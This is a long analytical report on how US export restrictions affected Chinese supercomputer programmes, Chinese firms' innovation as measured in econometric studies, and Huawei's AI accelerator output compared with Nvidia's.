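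China returned to the top of the ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, one of the four centres listed in 2021. *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings* (Xin, 2026) reports that it scored 2.198 exaflops, against 1.809 for the previous leader, the American machine El Capitan. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that LineShine kept first place in November. Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, had announced the Chinese coprocessor for Tianhe-2 eleven years earlier.

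| Date | Machine and centre | Chips that do most of the arithmetic | Linpack speed, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2, Guangzhou | Intel Xeon Phi | 33.9 |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight, Wuxi | SW26010 | 93 |
| March 2021 | OceanLight, Wuxi (unranked) | Newer Sunway processor | 1,050, reportedly |
| June 2026 | LineShine, Shenzhen | LX2 | 2,198 |

On these figures, the speed of China's fastest known machine grew by about 40 percent a year from 2013 to 2016, 67 percent a year from then until March 2021, and only 15 percent a year since. The faster growth after 2016 is consistent with the idea that the 2015 ban spurred Chinese engineers on, and the slowdown since 2021 with the idea that losing foreign factories held them back. The anonymous source of 2021 also described a Chinese plan for a 20-exaflop machine by 2025, about nine times LineShine's score.

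Neither inference is reliable. American machines also became much faster between 2016 and the early 2020s, then improved more slowly. El Capitan is only about a third faster than Frontier, the American machine before it. China may also have faster computers that it hasn't disclosed. The dates when the Chinese chip projects began are more reliable evidence.

### Were the chips already on the way?

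TaihuLight would almost certainly have used Chinese processors even without US sanctions. The Jinan centre had installed an earlier Sunway machine with Chinese processors, BlueLight, in 2011, and its 16-core chip was already the third generation of its family.

The design of TaihuLight's own chip, the SW26010, is also on record. In *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (2015), Zheng, Li and colleagues, engineers at a state laboratory in Wuxi, describe a processor with 4 managing cores and 256 computing cores. They had built a working prototype on reprogrammable chips, which engineers use to test a design before a factory makes it. The SW26010 has the same number of each type of core, and TaihuLight's developers cite this paper for the chip's architecture. The journal received the manuscript on 13 November 2013, 15 months before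 the listing and nine months before Commerce contacted Intel. Zheng and colleagues revised it in October 2014, so the published version may include later work, but even the revision came four months before the listing.

The funding was also in place before the listing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge two state grants, whose numbers begin with 2013 and 2014. One came from the 863 Program, then China's main fund for high technology, and the other from a national project for processors and basic software. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that TaihuLight itself had 863 money and that programmers began work on a pilot system about a year before the paper appeared. Working hardware therefore existed by around the middle of 2015, only a few months after the listing, which is too little time to design and manufacture a new processor. Feldman concluded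 in 2016 that the ban had probably not affected TaihuLight's timetable.

The Sunway programme was plausibly itself a response to earlier American restrictions, a difficulty that the ZTE case also raised. The United States had limited exports of powerful computers for decades, and a military institute had good reason to want processors that no foreign government could withhold or tamper with. Even if it was such a response, the credit for TaihuLight would go to that long history of export controls and not to the 2015 listing.

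The Matrix-2000 is a harder case. Feldman calls it NUDT's "plan B", which the university had to develop after the ban. Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, wrote in 2017 that NUDT had taken about two years to design and build it. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips*, written in July 2015, infers that NUDT had already been developing the chip for some time, because the university expected to install it within a year.

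These accounts can be reconciled, because NUDT probably had a design for the Matrix-2000, or much of one, before it had a reason to put it in Tianhe-2. The chip descends from digital signal processors, which are used for tasks such as radar, and Lu said that NUDT had long experience with them. She presented the new coprocessor five months after the listing and eleven months after Commerce's notice to Intel, and most of what her slide showed appeared in the finished chip two years later. No public document dates the start of the project, so the existence of an earlier design is an inference, and a weaker one than for the SW26010.

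### How long the ban delayed Tianhe-2

NUDT originally planned to finish the upgrade by the end of 2015, but by July 2015 it was aiming for 2016. In September 2017 the work was about a quarter done, and NUDT expected to complete it that November, about 23 months later than originally planned.

That probably overstates the effect of the ban, because Intel might not have delivered enough chips by the end of 2015. Oakforest-PACS, a Japanese machine that also used Knights Landing, was due to run at full size only in December 2016, according to a schedule reproduced in Dongarra's September 2016 slides, *International HPC Activities*. It needed 8,208 of the chips, whereas Tianhe-2 would have needed tens of thousands. The date was partly due to Japan's purchasing timetable, since the bids were not opened until April 2016. But if Tianhe-2 could not have had its Intel chips before the end of 2016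 either, the ban delayed it by about 11 months. A delay of one to two years seems a fair estimate.

During that time the Guangzhou centre went without about 40 petaflops of peak speed, equal to nearly three-quarters of the original machine's peak. It also got a somewhat weaker chip. Dongarra judged the Matrix-2000 to be about level with Knights Landing, but his slides list a peak of up to 3.46 teraflops for the Intel chip and 2.46 for the Matrix-2000. NUDT also had to write new software for the Matrix-2000, including a compiler and an operating system.

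It is less clear how much this held back research. In June 2014 Tianhe-2's customers were using only 34 percent of its capacity, according to Thesigers, partly because the machine was expensive to run and short of software. If demand was still that low in 2016, few scientists would have missed the extra speed. The United States says it was trying to slow nuclear weapons work, but there is no public evidence on whether it succeeded.

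China as a whole was not short of computing power in this period, since TaihuLight alone had a peak performance of 125 petaflops. But TaihuLight was in another city, and programs written for Intel chips would not run well on it. Dongarra found that programs typically worked on it straight away but were slow because they used only its few managing cores. A team of ten had to expand a climate program from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000 to use the machine properly.

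### What the listing changed

If the designs already existed, the ban mainly changed who used them. Three Chinese organizations were building towards exascale in 2015, and the US had listed only one, which allows a rough difference-in-differences comparison.

| Programme | Listed | Main processors before 2015 | What happened by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe (NUDT) | 2015 | American | Switched to Chinese coprocessors, kept Intel host processors |
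| Sunway (Jiangnan Institute) | 2019 | Chinese | Continued with Chinese processors |
| Sugon | 2019 | American | Continued with x86 processors |

Only the listed programme changed suppliers. Three cases are weak statistical evidence, but the listing clearly caused some domestic substitution, because NUDT had announced a plan to buy from Intel and abandoned it only when it could no longer do so. NUDT then became a large customer for a Chinese chip that might otherwise have been used only in military radar sets.

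The effect did not spread far. In June 2016 China had a third of the TOP500's machines, or about 167, and 91 percent of all machines on the list used Intel processors. Even if every machine without Intel processors had been Chinese, some 120 of China's machines, or more than seven in ten, would still have used Intel. Sixteen months after the ban, China's ordinary supercomputer buyers, who could still get American chips, were still buying them. One would expect this from a measure that affected four institutions, and it supports the view that a listing mostly affects the institute and not the industry.

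The ban may also have influenced national policy. In September 2015 Thesigers noted that China had no long-term national programme for exascale computing. A year later, Dongarra reported in his slides that the government was pushing to build a domestic industry and planned an exascale machine without American chips. He summed up the new attitude as "Anything but from the US". China was due to write a new five-year plan in 2016 anyway, and would very likely have included exascale in it, since two Chinese machines had led the TOP500. The exclusion of American chips is easier to connect to the ban. It would have suited the Sunway engineers even without the ban, but NUDT had been content with Intel until 2014.

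Sugon had not switched and seems to have counted on American technology, since Dongarra's slides put AMD, with a question mark, next to its future processors. The 2019 listing hit both Sugon and its chip designer. The news of China's exascale machines that leaked in 2021 concerned the Sunway and Tianhe lines, not Sugon's. This is weak evidence that NUDT benefited from being forced to switch early and that four more years of access hurt Sugon, because Sugon's machine may have succeeded without being mentioned in the leak.

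### What LineShine can show about AI chips

When development of LineShine's hardware began in 2023, the Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for about two years and the country-wide chip controls were already in force. The machine is therefore little help in judging how much effect listing had beyond that of the country-wide controls.

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the processor, the LX2, as having 304 cores on two pieces of silicon, with 32 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package. Most leading machines pair ordinary processors with separate accelerators. The LX2 has no separate accelerator because each core contains its own circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. The cores follow the Armv9 design rules, which come from the British company Arm, so even this chip isn't entirely Chinese.

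According to published figures, LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, for a total of 45,360 processors and 13.79 million cores.

Linpack requires calculations to about 16 significant digits. AI models need far fewer, so chip designers fit in many more low-precision circuits. A related test, HPL-MxP, does most of the work at low precision and then corrects the result. Dongarra gives LineShine's HPL-MxP score as 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its Linpack score. LineShine ranks first on Linpack but only fourth on HPL-MxP, which relies mostly on the kind of arithmetic that matters for AI.

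At high precision, LineShine's LX2 processor nearly matches Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, with 60 teraflops to the H100's 67. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, the LX2 reaches 241 teraflops and the H100 about 990, while both draw around 700 watts. On paper, all of LineShine's processors together therefore equal about 11,000 H100s at that precision. ByteDance's project in Malaysia, with about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips, would have more than three times as much compute for AI even if each chip only matched an H100.

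First place in the TOP500, which LineShine holds, also means less than it did in 2016. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and AI companies mostly don't, so the list leaves out most of the world's largest AI computers. According to Shilov, the November 2026 list had the fewest new systems in its 33 years because AI data centres were taking so much of the new hardware.

Some of the engineering should carry over to AI. LineShine's 22,680 nodes need a very fast network, as an AI cluster does. Its programs keep an average of 84 percent of their efficiency as they spread across more of the machine, and its software works with PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models. Its designers also seem to have corrected a serious weakness of TaihuLight, whose memory was too slow for its processors. On a test that depends on moving data, TaihuLight reached 0.3 percent of its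 peak speed and El Capitan 0.6 percent. LineShine reaches almost 1 percent, which shows that a listed centre and its partners have kept learning.

The comparison is weakest on manufacturing. Dongarra writes that the LX2's manufacturer and production process "are not stated". The chip's date makes legal production at TSMC very unlikely, because footnote 4 has covered the Shenzhen centre since October 2022. An illegal route is possible, since Huawei got its chiplets from TSMC through shell companies, but a Chinese factory seems more likely. NUDT said the Matrix-2000 was made in China but would not disclose the process either. Outsiders cannot use LineShine to measure China's capacity to make advanced chips without knowing who made the LX2, how, and at what cost.

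Even if a Chinese factory made all 45,360 of them, that is a small number. The important quantity is the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. New processes often have low yields, and a chipmaker without the best tools may take longer to raise them. As a rough illustration, suppose a wafer holds 60 pieces of silicon like the LX2's and costs $10,000 to process, and a factory can process 20,000 wafers a month. These figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them.

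| | LineShine | One million accelerators, two pieces of silicon each |
|---|---|---|
| Working pieces needed | 90,720 | 2,000,000 |
| Wafers at 60 percent yield | 2,520 | 55,556 |
| Wafers at 20 percent yield | 7,560 | 166,667 |
| Extra cost of the lower yield | $50 million | $1.1 billion |
| Factory time at 20 percent yield | 11 days | 8 months |

A government can easily absorb the extra expense and lost factory time in the first column. TaihuLight cost 1.8 billion yuan, or about $280 million, including the building and software, and Tianhe-2 cost at least 2.4 billion yuan, most of it from the city of Guangzhou. An extra $50 million would be a nuisance in a budget of that size, and the factory would lose less than two weeks. The sponsor wants one machine and its prestige, and does not have to sell computing time at a competitive price.

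A company that makes accelerators for the whole country loses chips to the lower yield on every batch. Factory time may be a bigger problem than money, since the state could cover the $1.1 billion. The order would take up a factory for eight months, compared with less than three at the higher yield, and the factory couldn't make anything else in that time. A subsidy can't increase the supply of wafers until someone builds another factory and finds the tools for it, which the country-wide controls restrict.

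## Statistical studies of Chinese companies under US export restrictions

Three supercomputer programmes are too few for statistics, but the Entity List names more than a thousand Chinese organizations, most of them companies, which leave records such as patents, research budgets and payrolls. Several teams have used these records to estimate the effects of American restrictions, with conflicting results. Some find that restricted companies invent less afterwards, others find that they invent more, and one finds no change in their research spending.

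### How the comparison works

Suppose a group of companies filed 50 patents each a year before Washington listed them and 54 a year afterwards. The increase doesn't show that listing helped, because Chinese companies in general were filing more patents every year. A difference-in-differences study compares the listed companies with similar unlisted ones, which in this invented example went from 50 to 60.

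| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Similar unlisted companies | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Difference | | | −6 |

If the listed companies would otherwise have kept pace, they would have filed 60 patents. On that assumption, listing reduced their filings by 6, or 10 percent, even though they filed more than ever before.

Economists often make this comparison in logarithms, which turn percentage changes into differences: ln(54/50) − ln(60/50) = −0.105. With many companies and years, they estimate the number from an equation such as

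ln(patents) = *β* × *L* + company effect + sector-and-year effect

*L* is 1 once a company is on the list and 0 otherwise. The company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the sector-and-year effect accounts for changes across a whole industry in a given year. *β* is the estimated effect of listing after these adjustments.

This comparison assumes that the two groups would have kept pace without the listing. Researchers can't test this directly, so they check whether the groups moved together before the listing and try to pair each listed company with an unlisted one that has a similar record. In the example, the loss is 11 patents only if the listed companies would otherwise have reached 65. If they would have reached only 52, listing raised their total by 2.

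Huawei's research spending shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) uses figures from the company's annual reports: 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018, the year before the US added Huawei to its Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022. Spending grew by about 19 percent a year before the listing and 12 percent a year after it, so the continued rise doesn't show that sanctions spurred research. The slowdown doesn't prove that the listing did harm either, since large budgets tend to grow more slowly and no other Chinese company is similar enough to Huawei to serve as a comparison.

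### Fewer patents at companies with American partners

In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 listed Chinese companies in a worldwide patent database. Their main estimate uses those that Washington listed between 2013 and 2019. They matched each one with a company in the same sector that had been patenting for about as long, owned a similar stock of patents and had filed a similar number the year before.

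Cao and colleagues estimate *β* at −0.104, which means that listed companies filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than they otherwise would have. After adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one, they found a fall of 14.0 percent. The fall in high-technology patents became clear only two years after listing. Listed companies also filed fewer patents abroad, but this is weaker evidence of lost inventiveness, because a company that expects to sell less abroad has less reason to protect its inventions there.

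The entire drop in patent filings came from companies that had worked with American inventors before being listed. Companies without such partners did not file significantly fewer patents, and in some estimates they filed more, apparently because some filed in years when they otherwise would not have. Once listed, companies named fewer American inventors on their patents and more inventors from richer Asian economies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

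Losing American colleagues may have caused the fall, since patenting at unsanctioned Chinese companies is also more closely associated with American collaboration than with European or Asian collaboration. But companies with American partners probably also use more American equipment and software, and losing those could produce the same pattern.

Companies in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock lost less than others, and so did companies in sectors where China was already close to the American level.

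### More patents after the 2007 rule on military uses

The most striking evidence that restrictions can stimulate invention comes from an older rule. In June 2007 the US began requiring a licence to export certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The rule did not name specific companies.

A draft of the US export restrictions covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after public comment. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare companies that had imported at least one of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with a comparison group that had imported only the dropped ones.

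This is a better comparison than most, because officials had considered restricting both sets of goods. But they chose what to drop mainly by military usefulness, so the restricted goods included machine tools, lasers and jet engines, while the dropped ones included textile machinery and laboratory reagents. Companies that buy such different goods might have developed differently even without the restrictions.

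The rule cut imports of the restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Imports from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign sellers replaced only part of the lost US supply. Affected companies then raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. They patented more both in fields related to the restricted goods and in unrelated fields.

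Those percentages start from a low base. Before 2007, only about 12 percent of the companies filed any patent in a typical year, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. The evidence is stronger for the increase in patents than for the increase in research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more strictly on size, growth and research history, patents still rose significantly but research spending did not. The affected companies' sales were 3.4 percent lower than they would have been without the rule, so the extra invention had not made up for the lost imports by 2013.

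Liu and her co-authors also studied 1,321 Chinese companies that made the restricted kinds of goods and sold to the affected importers. These suppliers' patents in related fields rose by 361 percent, from about two a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. This was the largest effect in any of these studies. The suppliers' total patents and research spending did not change significantly, which suggests that they redirected their research towards the restricted goods more than they expanded it.

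The study's sample may contain too many successes because it identifies suppliers from records of who sold to whom, which begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that developed a good substitute in 2009 may have won its customers because of it, while one that tried and failed may have had no customers left by 2014.

### Smaller companies, with little sign of insolvency

In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) measured the companies' finances instead of their inventions. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They started with 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List and found 149 companies with enough financial data between 2012 and 2024. They compared these with companies in the same industries that were not on the list.

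Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent on average. The drop in revenue grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, though the five-year figure comes only from companies that were listed before 2020. Profits and solvency, the ability to meet long-term debts, did not change significantly.

The solvency result provides little information about how many companies go out of business because they were listed. The sample includes only companies with at least three years of data after listing, so it leaves out any that failed quickly. Albertson and colleagues also could not distinguish companies that had closed from those that had only stopped reporting.

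A 58 percent fall in revenue is surprisingly large for a measure that restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell. The paper suggests that products got worse without American parts, that customers avoided a risky supplier, or that companies could not fill their orders. Some of the business may also have moved, since a company on the list can pass orders, staff and patents to a sister company that is not. Inspur's subsidiaries, for instance, stayed off the list for two years after their parent was added. The data can't show how often business moved this way. If it was common, the companies on the list shrank much more than the business groups they belong to.

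### Does research spending rise?

Hayakawa and Yang, economists in Thailand and Taiwan, studied manufacturing and information technology companies whose shares trade in Shanghai or Shenzhen. They compared companies that the US government listed between 2018 and 2022 with unlisted companies with similar productivity, ownership and subsidy histories.

They found no significant change in research spending. Their most precise estimate is a fall of about 5 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. That range is consistent with a modest cut but not with a large increase, although another of their methods gives a much wider range. They followed companies only until the year after listing.

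Government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23 percent. The increase went mainly to companies whose licence applications face a presumption of denial, as BAAI's do. Companies whose applications Washington reviewed case by case built up their inventories instead, perhaps because they feared stricter treatment later.

Several other studies have found increases in research spending or innovation. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that publicly traded manufacturers raised their research intensity, meaning research spending relative to company size, by 16.58 percent in the year after listing, but their innovation output stayed flat or fell. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) finds that both patent applications and research intensity rose, chiefly at companies with strong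 competitors and high costs. Hayakawa and Yang summarise two earlier studies, by Anwar and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, that found more innovation after listing.

*The Impact of U.S. Entity List Sanctions on Independent Innovation* (Li, Li and Li, 2024) finds a more negative result for publicly traded computer and communications companies. Innovation fell after companies were added to the Entity List, but mostly in the short term, and the effect was fading by 2021, when the data end.

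| Study | Restriction | Years of data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Listing, 2013–2019 | From 2006 | Patents down 9.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Certain goods, 2007 | 2000–2013 | Patents up 41.3%, research spending up 49.1% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Listing | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, no significant change in solvency |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Listing, 2018–2022 | 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |
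| Hu and colleagues | Listing | 2013–2022 | Research intensity up 16.58%, little or no gain in output |
| Li and colleagues | Listing | 2013–2021 | Innovation down at first, then recovering |
| Zhang and colleagues | Listing | 2017–2022 | Patents and research intensity up |

Huawei, the most prominent company on the list, has no publicly traded shares, so the studies of publicly traded companies leave it out.

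### Why the results clash

The sharpest conflict, between 41.3 percent more patents and 9.9 percent fewer, arises partly because the two results concern different policies. The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, which gave an affected company a specific problem to solve. The company could still buy other American products, and its American partners had no official warning against it. Listing covers nearly everything American and puts the company's name on a public blacklist, so it also drives away people who could help the company solve its problems.

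The companies also differed in their patenting history. Most importers in the 2007 study had never patented much, so they had plenty of room to patent more, while companies on the Entity List already patented heavily and had foreign partners they could lose.

Results also depend on whether studies measure what goes into research, such as spending, or what comes out, such as patents. Hu and colleagues found that spending rose without a rise in patents. Patents also lag behind the research they describe. An application filed six months after a company is listed probably covers work done before the listing, so a quick rise in patents may mean that the company has decided to patent more of what it already knows.

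Another problem with research intensity, which Hayakawa and Yang point out, is that it rises if the company shrinks. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and keeps spending 10 on research. If its assets fall by 6 percent, roughly the fall they estimate, its research intensity rises by 6 percent. If its assets fall by 36 percent, the average in the MITRE study, its research intensity rises by 56 percent.

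This probably explains some of the reported increases but not all of them. A 6 percent fall in assets explains less than half of the 16.58 percent rise that Hu and colleagues report, and in one of their estimates spending itself rises. Hayakawa and Yang object that this estimate does not account for how Washington chooses companies. But they find no significant rise in the ratio in their own data either, so they give a reason to doubt the earlier results without reproducing them.

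Washington tends to list companies that are already doing well. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be listed. Zhang and colleagues treat listing as an outside shock because companies can hardly predict it, but a listing can surprise a company without being random. If officials pick companies whose research is growing fast, those companies will outpace the rest whether or not listing affects them.

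Subsidies make the results harder to interpret. When Beijing compensates a listed company, the studies measure the combined effect of the sanction and the compensation. That is the right measure of whether listing slows a company in practice, but a poor test of the claim that scarcity makes companies inventive, because the money might have paid for the same research without any sanction. Compensation can also distort the comparison group. Albertson and colleagues describe research finding that state help for sanctioned Russian companies left others short of credit. If the same happened in China, unlisted companies would do worse and listed ones would look better than they should.

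The comparison group can also be misleading because listing one company affects others in its field. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese companies in the same technology fields also filed fewer patents, though their decline was slightly smaller than that of the listed companies. In the invented example, suppose the unlisted companies would have reached 63 patents if the US had not restricted any company in their field. The true loss to listed companies would then be 9 patents, not 6. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a draft that its authors call very preliminary, finds the opposite, with unlisted companies in the same industries doing more research. If so, comparing listed companies with unlisted ones would understate any stimulus to the listed companies' research.

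The effects of export restrictions are hard to separate from those of American tariffs in the same years. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese companies with more exposure to the tariffs filed fewer patents. Sector-and-year effects remove the tariff harm that was equal across an industry, but not the extra harm to companies that exported more than others in their industry. Companies on the Entity List were unusually international, so they may have suffered more of this extra harm.

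Even the studies that followed companies for longer disagree about the lasting effects. The fall in innovation that Li and colleagues found soon faded, and the increase after the 2007 rule grew with time. But the fall in high-technology patents took two years to become clear, and the revenue losses in the MITRE study kept growing. Perhaps companies' innovation recovers while their revenue stays lower, but no study has tracked both in the same companies for long enough to tell.

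### State-owned companies

The disagreement most relevant to a state institute is about ownership. Liu and her co-authors find that private companies account for the increase in innovation after the 2007 rule, while Hu and colleagues find that listing raised research intensity more at state-owned companies.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The study of the 2007 rule has 70,311 annual observations of private companies but only 972 of state-owned ones. The estimated rise in the chance of filing a patent is 3.1 percentage points for private companies (margin of error from about 1.5 to 4.7) and 2.1 points for state-owned companies (about −22 to +27). So state-owned companies may have responded as strongly as private ones, much more strongly, or in the opposite direction.

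The two studies also measure different things. Beijing can tell a state-owned company to spend more on research and give it the money, so its research budget may well respond faster than a private company's. More spending may not lead to more inventions, and Hu and colleagues find no increase in invention for listed companies as a whole. The evidence is compatible with state-owned companies spending more and private companies inventing more, but it is too limited to establish either.

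### What carries over to institutes and their suppliers

No study here measures how listing affects research institutes. Cao and colleagues excluded research institutes and government agencies from their sample but kept companies affiliated with them. The other studies rely on company accounts, customs records or stock market listings, which institutes such as BAAI don't have.

None of these studies measures compute either. Patent counts are a poor substitute, because an institute can train a better model without patenting anything, or file many patents without the chips to train one. A 9.9 percent fall in patents therefore can't be used to estimate a delay in months or a loss in model quality.

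Timing also limits the comparison, because nearly all the listings in these studies came before the country-wide chip controls and BAAI's came after them. Being listed therefore probably has less added effect on BAAI's hardware than it had on the hardware of companies listed in 2019. There is no similar reason to expect a smaller loss of partners.

We can expect with moderate confidence that listing would harm an institute with close American collaborators more than one without. The direct evidence is about inventors at companies, and researchers' publications may follow a different pattern. The Chinese government would probably also replace at least some of a listed institute's lost resources, as it seems to have done for companies under a presumption of denial. The finding that companies' revenue collapsed hardly applies to a publicly funded institute.

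The evidence on suppliers is more consistent. Besides the rise in related patents after 2007, Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in upstream fields, whose inventions the sanctioned fields build on, and fell in downstream fields, which build on the sanctioned ones. (Their conclusion attributes the increase to downstream fields, but their formulas and results place it in upstream ones.) Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that Chinese suppliers' share prices rose around the date Washington listed one of their customers, while American suppliers' prices fell. Albertson and colleagues also cite a study by Crosignani and others, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that Chinese companies replaced the American suppliers they lost with ones from China and other countries.

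These studies use different data and have different weaknesses, so it is fairly safe to say that American restrictions push Chinese suppliers to work on substitutes. Patents and share prices don't measure how good those substitutes are.

Listing a single institute is much less certain to have this effect. The 2007 rule changed the purchases of thousands of importers at once, and one institute buys far less than they did. In the World Bank study, a technology field counted as sanctioned only if a listed company was among its leading Chinese patenters or held more than a tenth of its patents. The institute's chip supplier may also be on the Entity List, as Cambricon and Inspur are. It would then gain an order from the institute's listing but be hurt by its own.

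## Counting Chinese AI chips against demand

Finding out whether a Chinese laboratory can get enough good chips requires counting them, because patents and share prices can't show it. In 2026 China is making more AI accelerators than ever but is still badly short of them. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce about 1.5 million this year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Those chips together will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the accelerators Nvidia makes in the same year.

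These figures mostly reflect the country-wide chip controls, but they matter to a listed institute too, since it has to rely on Chinese chips.

### Converting a Huawei chip into H100s

One accelerator can do many times the work of another, so a simple count of chips is misleading. Analysts instead convert each model into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

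An accelerator runs faster when it works with shorter, less precise numbers, so the conversion has to compare like with like. Epoch AI uses the chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision and divides it by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraflops. Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, reaches about 1,000 teraflops:

1,000 / 1,979 = 0.505 H100-equivalents

The older Ascend 910C doesn't natively support FP8, the 8-bit format behind these figures, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. By that measure it counts as about 0.76 of an H100, more than the Ascend 950 that is replacing it. The 950 has much less silicon, with two pieces of about 400 square millimetres compared with two of about 665 in the 910C.

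The 950 does better at 4-bit precision, where it reaches 2,000 teraflops. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so the two chips are about level on work that tolerates precision that low. But Nvidia's newer B300 reaches 13,500 teraflops at 4 bits, nearly seven times the 950's figure.

The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT, the version of the 950 with the fastest memory, costs about $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar. A laboratory whose work depends mainly on memory speed might therefore find the 950DT reasonable value, if it could buy them.

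### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators. The Decoder reports that the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024.

Epoch AI worked out how many chips Huawei could equip in 2026 with memory from each of its sources. The last column of the table uses the conversion rates above.

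| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese fast memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled fast memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Even at the extremes of the estimates' margins of error, Huawei reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's compute. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with a seventh of the performance, which leaves it with roughly 25 times less compute (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

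The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which relays a Bloomberg story, describes an earlier, smaller plan for 600,000 910Cs and at most 1.6 million dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside the chips. Each current Ascend chip contains two computing dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for only 800,000 chips. The larger estimate is about a year newer and probably better, but the two differ by nearly a factor of two, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as exact.

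The number of chips rises by 88 percent from 2025 to 2026. Computing power may rise more slowly because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. It would rise by about 45 percent if every Ascend sold in 2025 had been a 910C, but some were older, weaker models, so the actual increase is higher. This domestic growth rate determines how soon a buyer cut off from foreign chips catches up, but some of the growth comes from foreign parts that are running out.

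Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the computing power China produces, which would bring the national total for 2026 to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's.

### Manufacturing at SMIC

SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes most of the computing dies for the 950. It lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print some chip layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes factory time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

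The controls have not stopped progress. SemiAnalysis took apart a recent Huawei phone chip and concluded that SMIC can keep improving without the best machines, though every step adds cost and risk.

The yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered evenly,

yield = *e*^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip and an assumed yield of 70 percent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table uses the same defect rate for Huawei's accelerators and ignores the silicon wasted at the edge of each wafer.

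| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 19 | 62 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 7 | 16 |

Actual yields may be better, since chipmakers can salvage some faulty dies by switching off the broken part. Still, the comparison suggests that Huawei accepted a weaker chip because a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

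Huawei had avoided much of this problem by getting dies from TSMC through intermediaries. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines had poor yields and were unreliable, while Huawei was stockpiling Taiwanese dies. The Decoder puts the stockpile at more than 2.9 million, well above the two million in the CSIS article. The 910C also used South Korean memory, so the number of chips Huawei produced in 2025 overstates China's own manufacturing capacity.

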